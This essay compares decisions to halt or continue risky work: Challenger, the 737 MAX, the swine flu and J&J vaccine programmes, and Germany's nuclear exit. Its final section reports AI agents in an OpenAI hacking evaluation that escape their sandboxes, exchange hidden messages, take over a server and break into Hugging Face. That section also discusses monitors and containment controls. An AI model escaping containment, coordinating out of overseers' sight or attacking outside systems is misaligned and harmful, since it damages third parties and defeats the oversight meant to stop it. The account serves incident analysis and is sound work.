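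### What waiting would have cost

Challenger probably needed a delay of only a few days. The weather was unusually cold, and Florida afternoons in late January normally reach about 70°F, which would probably have made the O-rings warm enough. Mulloy's remark about April referred to a more disruptive measure, a permanent rule against launching below 53°F. The two sides could have postponed this launch and argued about the rule later. Small delays did matter to NASA, because two spacecraft had to leave for Jupiter in May or early June or wait a year, but a slip of a few days in January wouldn't necessarily have made it miss that window.

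Grounding the 737 MAX in November 2018 would have been far more expensive. It would have idled about 240 aircraft and forced Boeing to store new ones. The repair might not have been finished by April and, given what reviewers later found, might well have taken more than a year. By January 2020 Boeing expected the grounding to cost it $18.6 billion. Grounding the aircraft earlier would probably have saved 157 lives but perhaps not most of that money, since Boeing had to fix the faults either way. In both cases, continuing only postponed the halt, and after Challenger the shuttles stayed on the ground for 32 months.

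Knowing the outcome makes the warnings seem clearer than they were. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, found that people who have learned an outcome judge it to have been more likely beforehand, and don't notice that the knowledge has influenced them. Accident reports add to the problem because investigators rarely examine warnings that came to nothing. Rockwell's warning about ice is an exception. NASA received it within twelve hours of the warning about the O-rings, and both came from contractors who said they lacked the data to be sure. The Commission found that the ice had played no part in the accident. If the O-rings had held, a delay because of the ice would have been a false halt, though perhaps still a sensible one.

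It is fairer to judge these decisions only by what people knew when they made them. The managers on the evening call knew that the launch would be far colder than any before it, that gas had leaked past a seal on the coldest flight so far, and that the people who built the booster had first recommended against launching. They could have waited a few days for warmer weather. The FAA had to weigh a grounding of unknown length against a risk it had estimated and believed to be small, and it had an interim measure with some chance of working. Its mistake was to go three months without checking the figure that 99 crews in 100 would recover, when it could have put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator and counted how many did.

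## Halting on early evidence in public health and nuclear power

NASA and the FAA continued until an accident showed that the danger was real. Other officials have acted within days or weeks on evidence they knew to be thin. In 1976 the United States set out to vaccinate its whole population against swine flu, but halted the program in December. In April 2021 it paused the use of one of its COVID-19 vaccines for ten days. In March 2011 Germany shut down its oldest nuclear reactors four days after the Fukushima accident began and never restarted them.

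Although the swine flu decision was to start a programme, it belongs here because officials took expensive emergency action against a danger they couldn't measure, and the programme ended when they halted it based on early reports.

### Thirteen sick soldiers

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, came down with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight march and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified swine flu in him and three other recruits. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the health secretary who inherited the vaccination programme, reconstructs what happened next from interviews and official files.

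The virus worried the CDC for several reasons. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. People under 50 had no antibodies to the new virus. Its surface proteins differed from those of the flu then circulating, and leading experts assumed that a pandemic always followed such a change. Many also thought that pandemics occurred about once a decade, and the last had been in 1968.

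By March, investigators knew of 13 soldiers at Fort Dix who had fallen ill, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. They traced every case they found elsewhere in the world to pigs, and at Fort Dix an ordinary strain of flu had taken over. But the flu season was ending, so a month with little sign of the virus was weak evidence about the following winter.

On 10 March the CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met to discuss the findings. Most members put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but they kept these figures to themselves. The committee faced a real deadline, because manufacturers grow flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the supply for the next winter. If they slaughtered their roosters, as they usually did at that point, they couldn't start again for several months.

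David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo proposing that by this deadline the government not only order the vaccine but also commit to giving it to 213 million people, at a cost of $134 million. He called the situation "go or no go" and a pandemic a "strong possibility". On 15 March, after hearing Sencer's case, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

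In five days, escalation had therefore gone from seeming unlikely to seeming nearly certain, without any new evidence. Mathews had also merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Few of the experts expected it to be that deadly. If each outcome had a 20% chance, the upper end of the committee's range, the chance of both would be 4%. If each had a 2% chance, the chance of both would be 1 in 2,500.

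President Gerald Ford met a group of scientists on 24 March, among them Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands, and everyone raised theirs. One of those present told Neustadt and Fineberg that he later regretted not suggesting that they hold off vaccinating until they were sure the threat was real. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, six weeks after the CDC had identified the virus.

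### The question nobody answered

At the meeting on 10 March, Russell Alexander, a public health specialist from the University of Washington, had asked at what point, both in the preparations and in the progress of the disease, they would stop planning to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. According to a *New York Times* reporter who was there, nobody answered.

Sencer's staff had considered and rejected a vaccine stockpile the day before. The vaccine takes two weeks to protect people, but an infected person falls ill within days, and the staff feared that air travel would spread the virus across the country before clinics could respond. A senior colleague also warned Sencer of the blame that would follow if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

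A stockpile would have worked only if clinics could have vaccinated people before the virus reached them. Some sceptics in the states later said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if swine flu had reappeared. The two previous pandemics spread slowly enough for that. Asian flu reached the United States in June 1957 and peaked in October, and Hong Kong flu arrived in September 1968 and peaked around the end of the year. The autumn wave of 1918 was faster, and vaccine from a stockpile would have come too late for many of its victims.

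Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government should have separated making the vaccine from giving it. In their closing chapter, *Reflections* (available online from National Academies Press), they point out that only the order for eggs had a two-week deadline. Ford could have ordered the vaccine in March and made vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. This would have saved little money, since the vaccine accounted for $100 million of the budget, but it would have let the government decide later whether to vaccinate and spared people the side effects of a vaccine they might not need.

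Neustadt and Fineberg also recommend asking Alexander's question about every assumption behind a decision: what evidence, about which things, would make officials change course, and to what? They preferred having experts assign probabilities to each part of the problem and explain their differences. But they expected that future secretaries would have to settle for the question, because Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, had been proud of refusing to give Ford a number.

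Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, wanted fixed points at which the department would formally reconsider such a programme. Sencer replied that officials had reconsidered it three times, in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that was not enough, because Ford had announced the plan without saying what would make him drop it. As long as his advisers told him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, he had no grounds for changing his mind. The southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak, but the plan to vaccinate everyone went ahead.

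### Two scares in the autumn

Vaccination began on 1 October, after a long dispute over who would pay if the vaccine injured people. On 11 October three people over 70, all with heart disease, died soon after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. The county and nine states suspended vaccination.

A CDC official explained that about 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. If a million people of that age got a flu shot, more than 100 would therefore die within a day even if the vaccine were harmless. Laboratory tests cleared the suspect batch, and by 14 October the county and five of the states had announced that they would resume vaccination. The suspension was a false halt, but it lasted only days and ended when the tests resolved the concern that had prompted it. Better preparation might have prevented it. The CDC had expected such coincidental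 deaths but gave no advance warning because it thought that people might then refuse the vaccine.

The second scare concerned Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare illness that causes paralysis and occasionally death. In late November a Minnesota doctor reported a case in someone recently vaccinated. Denton Peterson, who ran the state's programme, called the CDC, but a physician there showed no interest in a single case. Within a week Peterson had learned of three more cases, one of them fatal, and Alabama and New Jersey soon reported others.

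These reports alone couldn't show that the vaccine was responsible. The country had an estimated 5,000 cases a year, so among 40 million vaccinated people, roughly 100 would have developed the syndrome within six weeks even without the vaccine. The CDC therefore surveyed neurologists in 11 states and compared vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones. The early results suggested a higher risk after vaccination, though they didn't convince all of Sencer's advisers.

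Cooper suspended the programme on 16 December because patients had to sign a consent form stating the risks, and this risk had not yet been measured. Officially, the suspension would last only while the CDC investigated, but after such a difficult year, the people involved took it to be the end of the programme.

Stopping the vaccinations was a good decision even though the link to Guillain-Barré syndrome was uncertain. The only case of swine flu that autumn without a direct connection to pigs had turned up in Missouri, so vaccination was bringing almost no benefit and any serious side effect outweighed it. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome Following Vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (Schonberger et al., 1979) later estimated slightly less than one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated. Neustadt and Fineberg put the deaths at about one per two million people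 vaccinated, or around 20 in total.

### The officials' defence

The new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February 1977. Almost thirty years later, Sencer and Donald Millar, who had worked with him on the programme, defended it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that for once the warning had come early enough to make vaccine before a pandemic. They add that the lack of further spread after Fort Dix wasn't reassuring, because in 1918 the first army camp outbreak came in spring and the disease didn't become widespread until late summer. The programme cost $137 million, which they consider trivial compared with the cost of a pandemic. They say it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

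A rough calculation partly supports them. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 70,000 Americans, a common estimate of the death toll in 1957, and the programme could have prevented half of those deaths. Even if the chance of a pandemic was only 2%, the lowest of the committee's private estimates, the programme would have saved 700 lives on average, far more than its side effects took, at a cost of under $200,000 per life saved.

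But this compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing. A stockpile would have saved most of the same 700 lives without the side effects, unless the virus spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. The early warning, the example of 1918 and the low cost were good reasons to make the vaccine. Only the fear of very fast spread was a reason to give it to people before a second outbreak, and officials had not tested the assumption behind that fear. Sencer and Millar themselves accept that the decision to begin vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves serious debate, and that a programme is harder to change or stop once a president has adopted it as his own.

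Neustadt and Fineberg were more worried about the next emergency. They thought the CDC had damaged its reputation and that people would be less likely to believe it if it raised the alarm again. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (Krause, 2006) also looks for lessons in the episode for future pandemics.

### Ten days without one vaccine

In 2021 American officials again had to assess a few cases of rare illness after vaccination, but this time the target disease was spreading. On 13 April the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medicines, recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine (CDC and FDA, 2021). Of the more than 6.8 million people who had received it, six women aged 18 to 48 had developed blood clots in the brain along with a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form.

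The agencies said the pause would give the CDC's advisory committee time to review the cases and assess what they meant, and give doctors time to learn how to recognise and treat the condition. Doctors needed to learn this urgently because they usually treat clots with heparin, which could be dangerous for these patients.

There were grounds for thinking that the true rate might be much higher than six cases in 6.8 million, which is less than one per million and by itself looks like a weak reason to stop using a vaccine during a pandemic. *Thrombosis and Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccination* (Schultz et al., 2021) had just described five cases (nearly 40 per million) among about 130,000 Norwegians who received AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way.

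Such a rate would have changed the decision for younger women. The CDC's model predicted that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would prevent six COVID-19 deaths over the following month (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021, *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*). Three of the first 15 American patients with the clotting syndrome had died. At that fatality rate, 30 cases per million doses would cause six deaths, as many as the vaccine would prevent in that month. In mid-April nobody could be sure whether the American rate of the syndrome was above or below 30 per million.

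The agencies could get an answer quickly because symptoms appeared 6 to 15 days after vaccination. Many people who would fall ill had already been vaccinated, so evidence continued to accumulate during the pause. By 23 April the agencies had confirmed 15 cases, all in women. The rate was 7.0 per million among women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 among older women. European regulators had also reported a possible link on 20 April, according to *Thrombotic events and COVID-19 vaccines*.

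The CDC also modeled two ways of restarting. Over six months at half the earlier pace, vaccinating all adults would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths and cause about 26 cases of the syndrome. Restricting the vaccine to people aged 50 and over would cut the cases to two but prevent only 54 to 257 deaths. This restriction would also be harder to run, and would take away a single-dose vaccine from younger people who were difficult to reach twice, such as homeless people. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume for all adults with a warning. The four opponents wanted stronger wording about the risk to younger women.

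### What the pause found, and what it missed

The measured risk kept rising after the pause.

| Date of count | Confirmed cases | Doses given | Cases per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2021 | 6 | 6.8 million | 0.9 |
| 23 April 2021 | 15 | 8.0 million | 1.9 |
| End of August 2021 | 54 | 14.1 million | 3.8 |

Clinical trials that stop early tend to exaggerate an effect, but here the first count was too low. Some patients hadn't yet fallen ill, and others had clots outside the brain, which doctors were slower to connect with the vaccine. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* mentions three such reports that came in during the pause. (Janssen is the Johnson & Johnson company that made the vaccine.)

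The evidence available after ten days also gave a distorted picture of who was at risk. In April the syndrome seemed to affect only women, mostly those under 50. By the end of August, men accounted for 17 of the 54 cases and women under 50 for fewer than half, according to *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022). The overall conclusion still held, because even the August rate for women under 50, 8.0 per million, was well below 30.

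Five of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause died, as did three of the 15 vaccinated after it. These numbers are too small to show whether the death rate changed, but there is no sign that educating doctors saved lives. Oliver and colleagues thought the severe cases probably progressed too fast for treatment to help. The case rate did fall by about half after the pause, from 4.9 to 2.5 per million doses, perhaps because the warning led younger women to choose other vaccines.

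The pause itself prevented very few injuries. The model's assumptions imply that about 1.1 million people would have received the vaccine during those ten days, and at the August rate about four of them would have developed the syndrome. If all 1.1 million had stayed unvaccinated for six months, between 65 and 160 of them would have died of COVID-19. The real loss was surely much smaller, because most of them could take another vaccine or wait until the end of April. Even so, avoiding four cases would be a weak justification for the pause. It is easier to justify by what officials could have learned, including that the risk was as high as in Norway.

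In April 2021 the committee mainly compared Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with no vaccine. By December the two messenger RNA vaccines, which were more effective, were also plentiful, so the committee compared Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with them and voted unanimously to prefer them.

### Did the pause put people off?

The public also sees a halt as a sign that something may be wrong. The FDA presented the pause as proof that its safety monitoring worked, while critics feared the pause would scare people away from vaccination altogether.

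The surveys that MacNeil and colleagues collected gave mixed results. In one, willingness to take Johnson & Johnson's vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% by 19 April. In another, 40% of people said they were more likely to get a COVID-19 vaccine than a month earlier, and 36% said their intentions hadn't changed. In a third, by the pharmacy company CVS Health, about half of unvaccinated people were less likely to accept any brand.

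The surveys asked different questions. The first was about a single brand. The second covered a month in which vaccines became much easier to get. The third included only people who hadn't yet been vaccinated, many of whom were probably reluctant already. None could show what the same people would have thought if the agencies had not announced a pause.

Vaccination figures don't show whether the pause reduced vaccination overall, either. Daily shots in the United States peaked in mid-April and then declined, but by then most of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had their shots, so a decline was likely even without the pause. There is good evidence that the pause damaged this vaccine's reputation, but only weak evidence either way about its effect on total vaccinations.

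### Germany's three-month moratorium

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. On 14 March the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, announced a three-month moratorium on her government's plan to let German reactors run longer. The next day she and the leaders of the states concerned agreed to shut down the seven oldest reactors for those three months. An eighth was already out of service because of faults, so 8 of the country's 17 reactors were now off.

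Merkel asked two bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of technical experts, reported in May that German plants were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima had been. It found weaker protection against aircraft crashes, especially at some of the oldest plants, but nothing that required shutting down all German plants immediately. An Ethics Commission of politicians, scholars and church leaders recommended giving up nuclear power within ten years. It accepted that Fukushima hadn't changed the risks of German reactors, but said the accident had changed how people saw those risks.

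The government followed the Ethics Commission's advice. On 30 June the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted 513 to 79 to keep the eight reactors closed and shut the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### The estimated cost of the exit

Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha studied the consequences in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly records from power plants to train a statistical model of how each plant responds to demand, prices and the output of other plants. They then used the model to estimate how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and compared this with how they did run. Coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

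Burning more coal adds fine particles and other pollutants to the air. In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis and his colleagues estimated that the added pollution caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, and that the exit's total cost was $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

The rule that compares the cost of a halt with the loss it prevents can be applied to these figures. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents that released very large amounts of radioactive material, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, eight reactors would have about a 0.1% chance of such an accident each year. If an accident cost €500 billion, more than twice what the Japanese government expected to pay for Fukushima, closing the eight reactors would prevent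 an average loss of about €550 million a year. That is less than a fifth of the lowest estimate of what the exit cost. Two accidents are a poor basis for a rate, but the true risk would have to be more than five times as high for the prevented loss to equal that estimate.

The estimate has several weak points. The figure of 1,100 deaths comes from a model of how pollution spreads and from studies of how it affects health, not from a count of deaths. The cost in euros depends on the value given to each life. Carbon emissions are also hard to assess because European power plants share a limited number of emission permits, and cuts elsewhere may partly offset extra emissions in Germany.

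Supporters of the exit also object to the comparison, arguing that wind and solar power replaced the reactors. Between 2010 and 2020, Germany's annual nuclear output fell by about 76 terawatt-hours and its annual renewable output rose by about 146, while electricity from coal roughly halved. However, wind and solar power could have replaced more coal if the reactors had kept running. The objection is stronger if the exit persuaded Germans to pay for more renewable energy, which is plausible but hard to show.

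The estimated cost of the 2011 decision also depends on the baseline. Without Fukushima, Germany would have followed the 2010 extension, and the estimates measure the cost of departing from it. The cost would be lower if measured against the earlier law, under which some of the eight reactors would have closed within a few years anyway.

### An older decision

That earlier law is the main evidence that Fukushima was less important than it seemed. In 2000 a Social Democrat and Green government agreed with the power companies to phase out nuclear energy, and it passed the law in 2002. The last reactors would have closed in the early 2020s. In late 2010 Merkel's coalition extended their lives by an average of 12 years, against strong opposition. The 2011 exit therefore returned Germany roughly to its old timetable, only months after the coalition had abandoned it.

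In *The Politics of Phase-Out*, Schreurs (2012), a political scientist who had sat on the Ethics Commission, traced Germany's nuclear exit to decades of protest, which had made nuclear power a central issue for the Greens and divided the country long before 2011. Jahn and Korolczuk (2012) made a similar argument in *German Exceptionalism*. This history helps explain why Britain and France kept their reactors after the same accident.

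Elections added to the pressure. The state of Baden-Württemberg, which had four reactors, voted on 27 March, and Merkel's party was in danger of losing power there for the first time in 58 years. According to leaked minutes of a meeting with industry leaders, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, linked the moratorium to the coming state elections. He said the minutes were wrong. Merkel's party still lost the state, and the Greens took over its government.

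Older commitments don't fully explain Germany's nuclear exit. The 2002 law didn't require eight reactors to close at once, and Merkel had defended nuclear power for years before the accident. Fukushima probably determined the date and speed of the exit, but the move toward an exit came from a dispute that was already about thirty years old.

The haste also had legal consequences. In 2013 a court in the state of Hesse ruled that the order to shut down the Biblis plant had been unlawful, partly because the state had not given the plant's operator, RWE, a proper hearing. In 2021 the federal government agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the nuclear exit.

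### When a halt buys information

A halt gives time to gather useful information if it reduces harm while evidence arrives and if that evidence can still change what happens next. The 2021 vaccine pause met both conditions. It stopped new exposures while people already vaccinated continued to supply evidence, and a committee that could recommend a restart was due to meet the next day. If the rate had turned out to be 40 per million, the committee would probably have voted differently.

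The German moratorium also had a deadline and a review, but switching the reactors off produced no evidence. Engineers could have checked the reactors' flood defences and backup power just as well while they were running, as Germany did with the nine that stayed on. There was also no sign that the danger in Germany was growing, so three more months of operation would have added very little risk. The engineers' fairly reassuring report didn't lead to a restart, because the government had come to see the question as which risks society should accept.

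A country may give up a technology on those grounds. It should then weigh the harm of a permanent exit from the start, as the Ethics Commission at least tried to do, instead of treating the decision as the next step after a temporary halt. Three months without eight reactors did relatively little harm. Nearly all the deaths that Jarvis and colleagues estimated occurred in the years that followed.

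The December 1976 suspension is harder to classify. It allowed the CDC to measure the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but no result could justify resuming the mass programme, because there was no swine flu to vaccinate against. A pause before October, with the vaccine in storage and officials watching for a second outbreak, would have been more useful. It would have cost little, since the vaccine was already paid for, and each week without a new case would have been further evidence that an epidemic was not coming.

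Officials can check beforehand whether a halt is of this kind by writing down which result would end it and which would extend it. The Pittsburgh authorities could have written in one sentence that they would resume if the laboratory cleared the batch. Sencer's committee could have done the same by answering Alexander's question.

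## OpenAI's decisions to stop and resume work in 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, stopped and restarted parts of its work several times in the second half of 2026. In July, AI agents it was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI investigated the danger itself, chose what to stop and decided when to start again, whereas the American health agencies had an outside committee to advise them on resuming vaccination in 2021. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's reasons comes from its own publications.

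### The alert of 27 June

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find security flaws in software and use them to break in. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. To prevent damage, it ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents could still fetch software from a shared internal server.

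According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June because something was scanning other machines in the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the shared server to leave one another messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

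They therefore knew that agents which were supposed to work alone were communicating and had got out of their sandboxes. There is no sign that they knew that an internal team had, in late May, seen an agent using such a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. There is also no sign that they knew that agents had obtained administrator rights on the shared server on 26 June, the day before the alert. Responders discovered this only on 5 July. Together, these facts meant that an agent that found a way out could tell the others.

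The staff had also found an explanation for the alert, and an explanation can reassure people even when it describes a fault. Agents in a hacking test are meant to hack, so the staff may have taken an alarm about hacking as a sign that the test was working. This is a guess, but if it is right, their reasoning resembled the gradual acceptance that Vaughan described at NASA.

Stopping would have caused little disruption, since an evaluation can resume a few days later and no customer depends on it. But it would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face only if it had led to a thorough investigation, because the agents later got out through a different flaw, which nobody at OpenAI knew about in June. If staff had stopped the evaluation, closed the first flaw and started again, which is roughly what happened a week later, the second flaw would still have been there.

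### Two days of repairs

Late on 4 July the agents used the shared server so heavily that it failed. An alert the next day led responders to examine it, and they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had taken control. They took the server offline that day, saved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they closed the route the agents had used, stopped giving new research jobs the same shared credential and limited the requests agents could make. They told the server software's maker about the flaw. On 7 July OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, and on 8 July agents reached the public internet again.

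According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of this response knew that agents had taken over a server, but they didn't know that the agents had been using it as a message board, or why that mattered. The post mentions that a team had noticed the messages in late May. According to the technical report, the responders of 27 June had noticed them too, only eight days before this response, which makes the gap in the leaders' knowledge look worse. Either the responders' finding never reached the leaders, or nobody explained to them why it mattered.

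The gap affected what the leaders thought they had to fix. They could safely restart after repairing the server if a fault in it was the whole problem. But if the problem was a group of agents that kept looking for ways out and shared what they found, the repair had closed only one way out, and the leaders needed to know whether the agents could find another. They could have tested this by running a few of the agents on the repaired server while people watched.

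They probably had the evidence to see this, because the agents had written their messages as files on the server, and OpenAI had saved the server's storage two days before it restarted the evaluations. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board, which may have made the trouble seem over, but agents set up a new one on 8 July.

The evaluation seems to have stopped because the server was taken offline, and nobody seems to have decided separately whether it was safe to run. When the server worked again, resuming was the default. Boeing and the FAA had likewise concentrated on the known fault after the first 737 MAX crash.

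### Eleven days without a decision

Between 8 and 19 July, OpenAI held no meeting to decide whether to halt work, because no alert had reached the people who would have called one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that more sets of agents started work on 10 and 11 July, as the break-in at Hugging Face was beginning. About 1,200 agents eventually used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and activity had dropped sharply by the end of 13 July. As far as anyone has shown, the attack wound down without anyone deciding to stop it.

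OpenAI already used automated monitors in many of its training runs to check its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. It hadn't applied the monitors to this evaluation, where they might have raised the alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, because by late August the company knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

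Monitoring a task increases the computing it needs by roughly 20%, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Like the pharmacy company's filter, monitors could have been worthwhile even if the on-call staff thought the danger too unlikely to justify stopping. The break-in later contributed to a two-week pause in training, so even a modest chance of preventing it would probably have justified using about 20% more computing on one evaluation.

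Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, after agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity linked to the shared server. The alert seemed unrelated to Hugging Face, but it led OpenAI to its own agents. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs that day, before they knew that anyone outside the company had been harmed.

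On 20 July OpenAI found login details for Hugging Face accounts among files the agents had left on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in to its own systems, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, and once they compared it, they could confirm the connection within a day. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, the companies might have compared evidence much later.

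OpenAI took ten days after the alert to complete the halt. It blocked ExploitGym altogether on 20 July and cut the research environment's connections to the internet. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of unreleased research models that had done most of the damage. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July staff shut down one more version from the same family, which they had found was still in light use.

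### What outsiders could check

Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both non-profits that study AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was too much to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

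OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the investigators looked mostly at the period from 7 July. That excluded the detection on 19 July and every shutdown after it. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope. The work of Wijk and colleagues is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did, but it can't confirm what the on-call staff knew on 27 June or what their leaders knew on 5 July. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account for that. Some of its admissions are embarrassing, which makes them more believable, but OpenAI could still have left out worse mistakes.

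The investigators took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they state that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

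A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and wanted legislation to require this after serious incidents. Access of this kind let the Rogers Commission question both Thiokol's engineers and the managers who overruled them. OpenAI's on-call staff and their leaders may well have had good reasons for their decisions in June and July, but investigators can't find out whether they did without such access.

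### Training pauses and the finding about Astra

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case and let each kind resume when it met the new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended.

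OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and the abilities of Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had made them more urgent. Two weeks later, it described the training pause as a response that followed the incident, meant to strengthen its research systems. These statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether either reason alone would have led OpenAI to slow down.

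OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of evaluations, and published it the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. The term comes from the company's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

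- it can find flaws that nobody knew about in many well-protected, important systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help;
- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

The framework's lower level, High, requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and the July incident had just shown why they matter at that stage.

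The decision about Astra reversed the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers had faced. OpenAI had to act if its staff couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, even if they couldn't show that it was. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls. Work that met them could continue, so the decision was a restriction by the definitions used here.

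*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the suspicion on 1 September. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. It had also scored 100% on a test of known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the test material in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The August restriction was therefore not a false halt, at least by OpenAI's own measurements. If OpenAI had waited for this confirmation, it would have worked under the old controls for another 25 days.

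### The restart of the largest run

On 26 August OpenAI said that its largest run was still on hold. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI had already described what it was waiting for:

- stronger isolation for work that runs code written by a model;
- separation from the internet, so that one compromised service wouldn't be enough to let an agent out;
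- monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol;
- more evidence, from smaller training runs, that the models behaved as intended.

These conditions are much broader than the repairs of early July because they cover how agents behave and whether staff would notice, as well as known flaws. However, OpenAI described them in general terms and gave no score or error rate that would have kept the run on hold. An outsider who read the posts before 28 August could not have predicted when the run would restart, or judged afterwards whether it had restarted too soon. OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

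The clearest published evidence that behaviour had improved concerns Astra itself. OpenAI placed tempting targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56% of the tests, but Astra never did. In another OpenAI test, where people tried to trick the models into fulfilling harmful requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

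A large drop on a test like this is encouraging, but the test reproduces the last incident, and OpenAI had been working since July to train its models to avoid the same mistakes. Astra's result may therefore be weaker evidence of how it would behave in situations that nobody has thought of. OpenAI accepted that future incidents might not resemble the one at Hugging Face. It began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days after publishing these results, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

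### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The company contained the incident and halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The halt was wider than July's, although the breach was much smaller.

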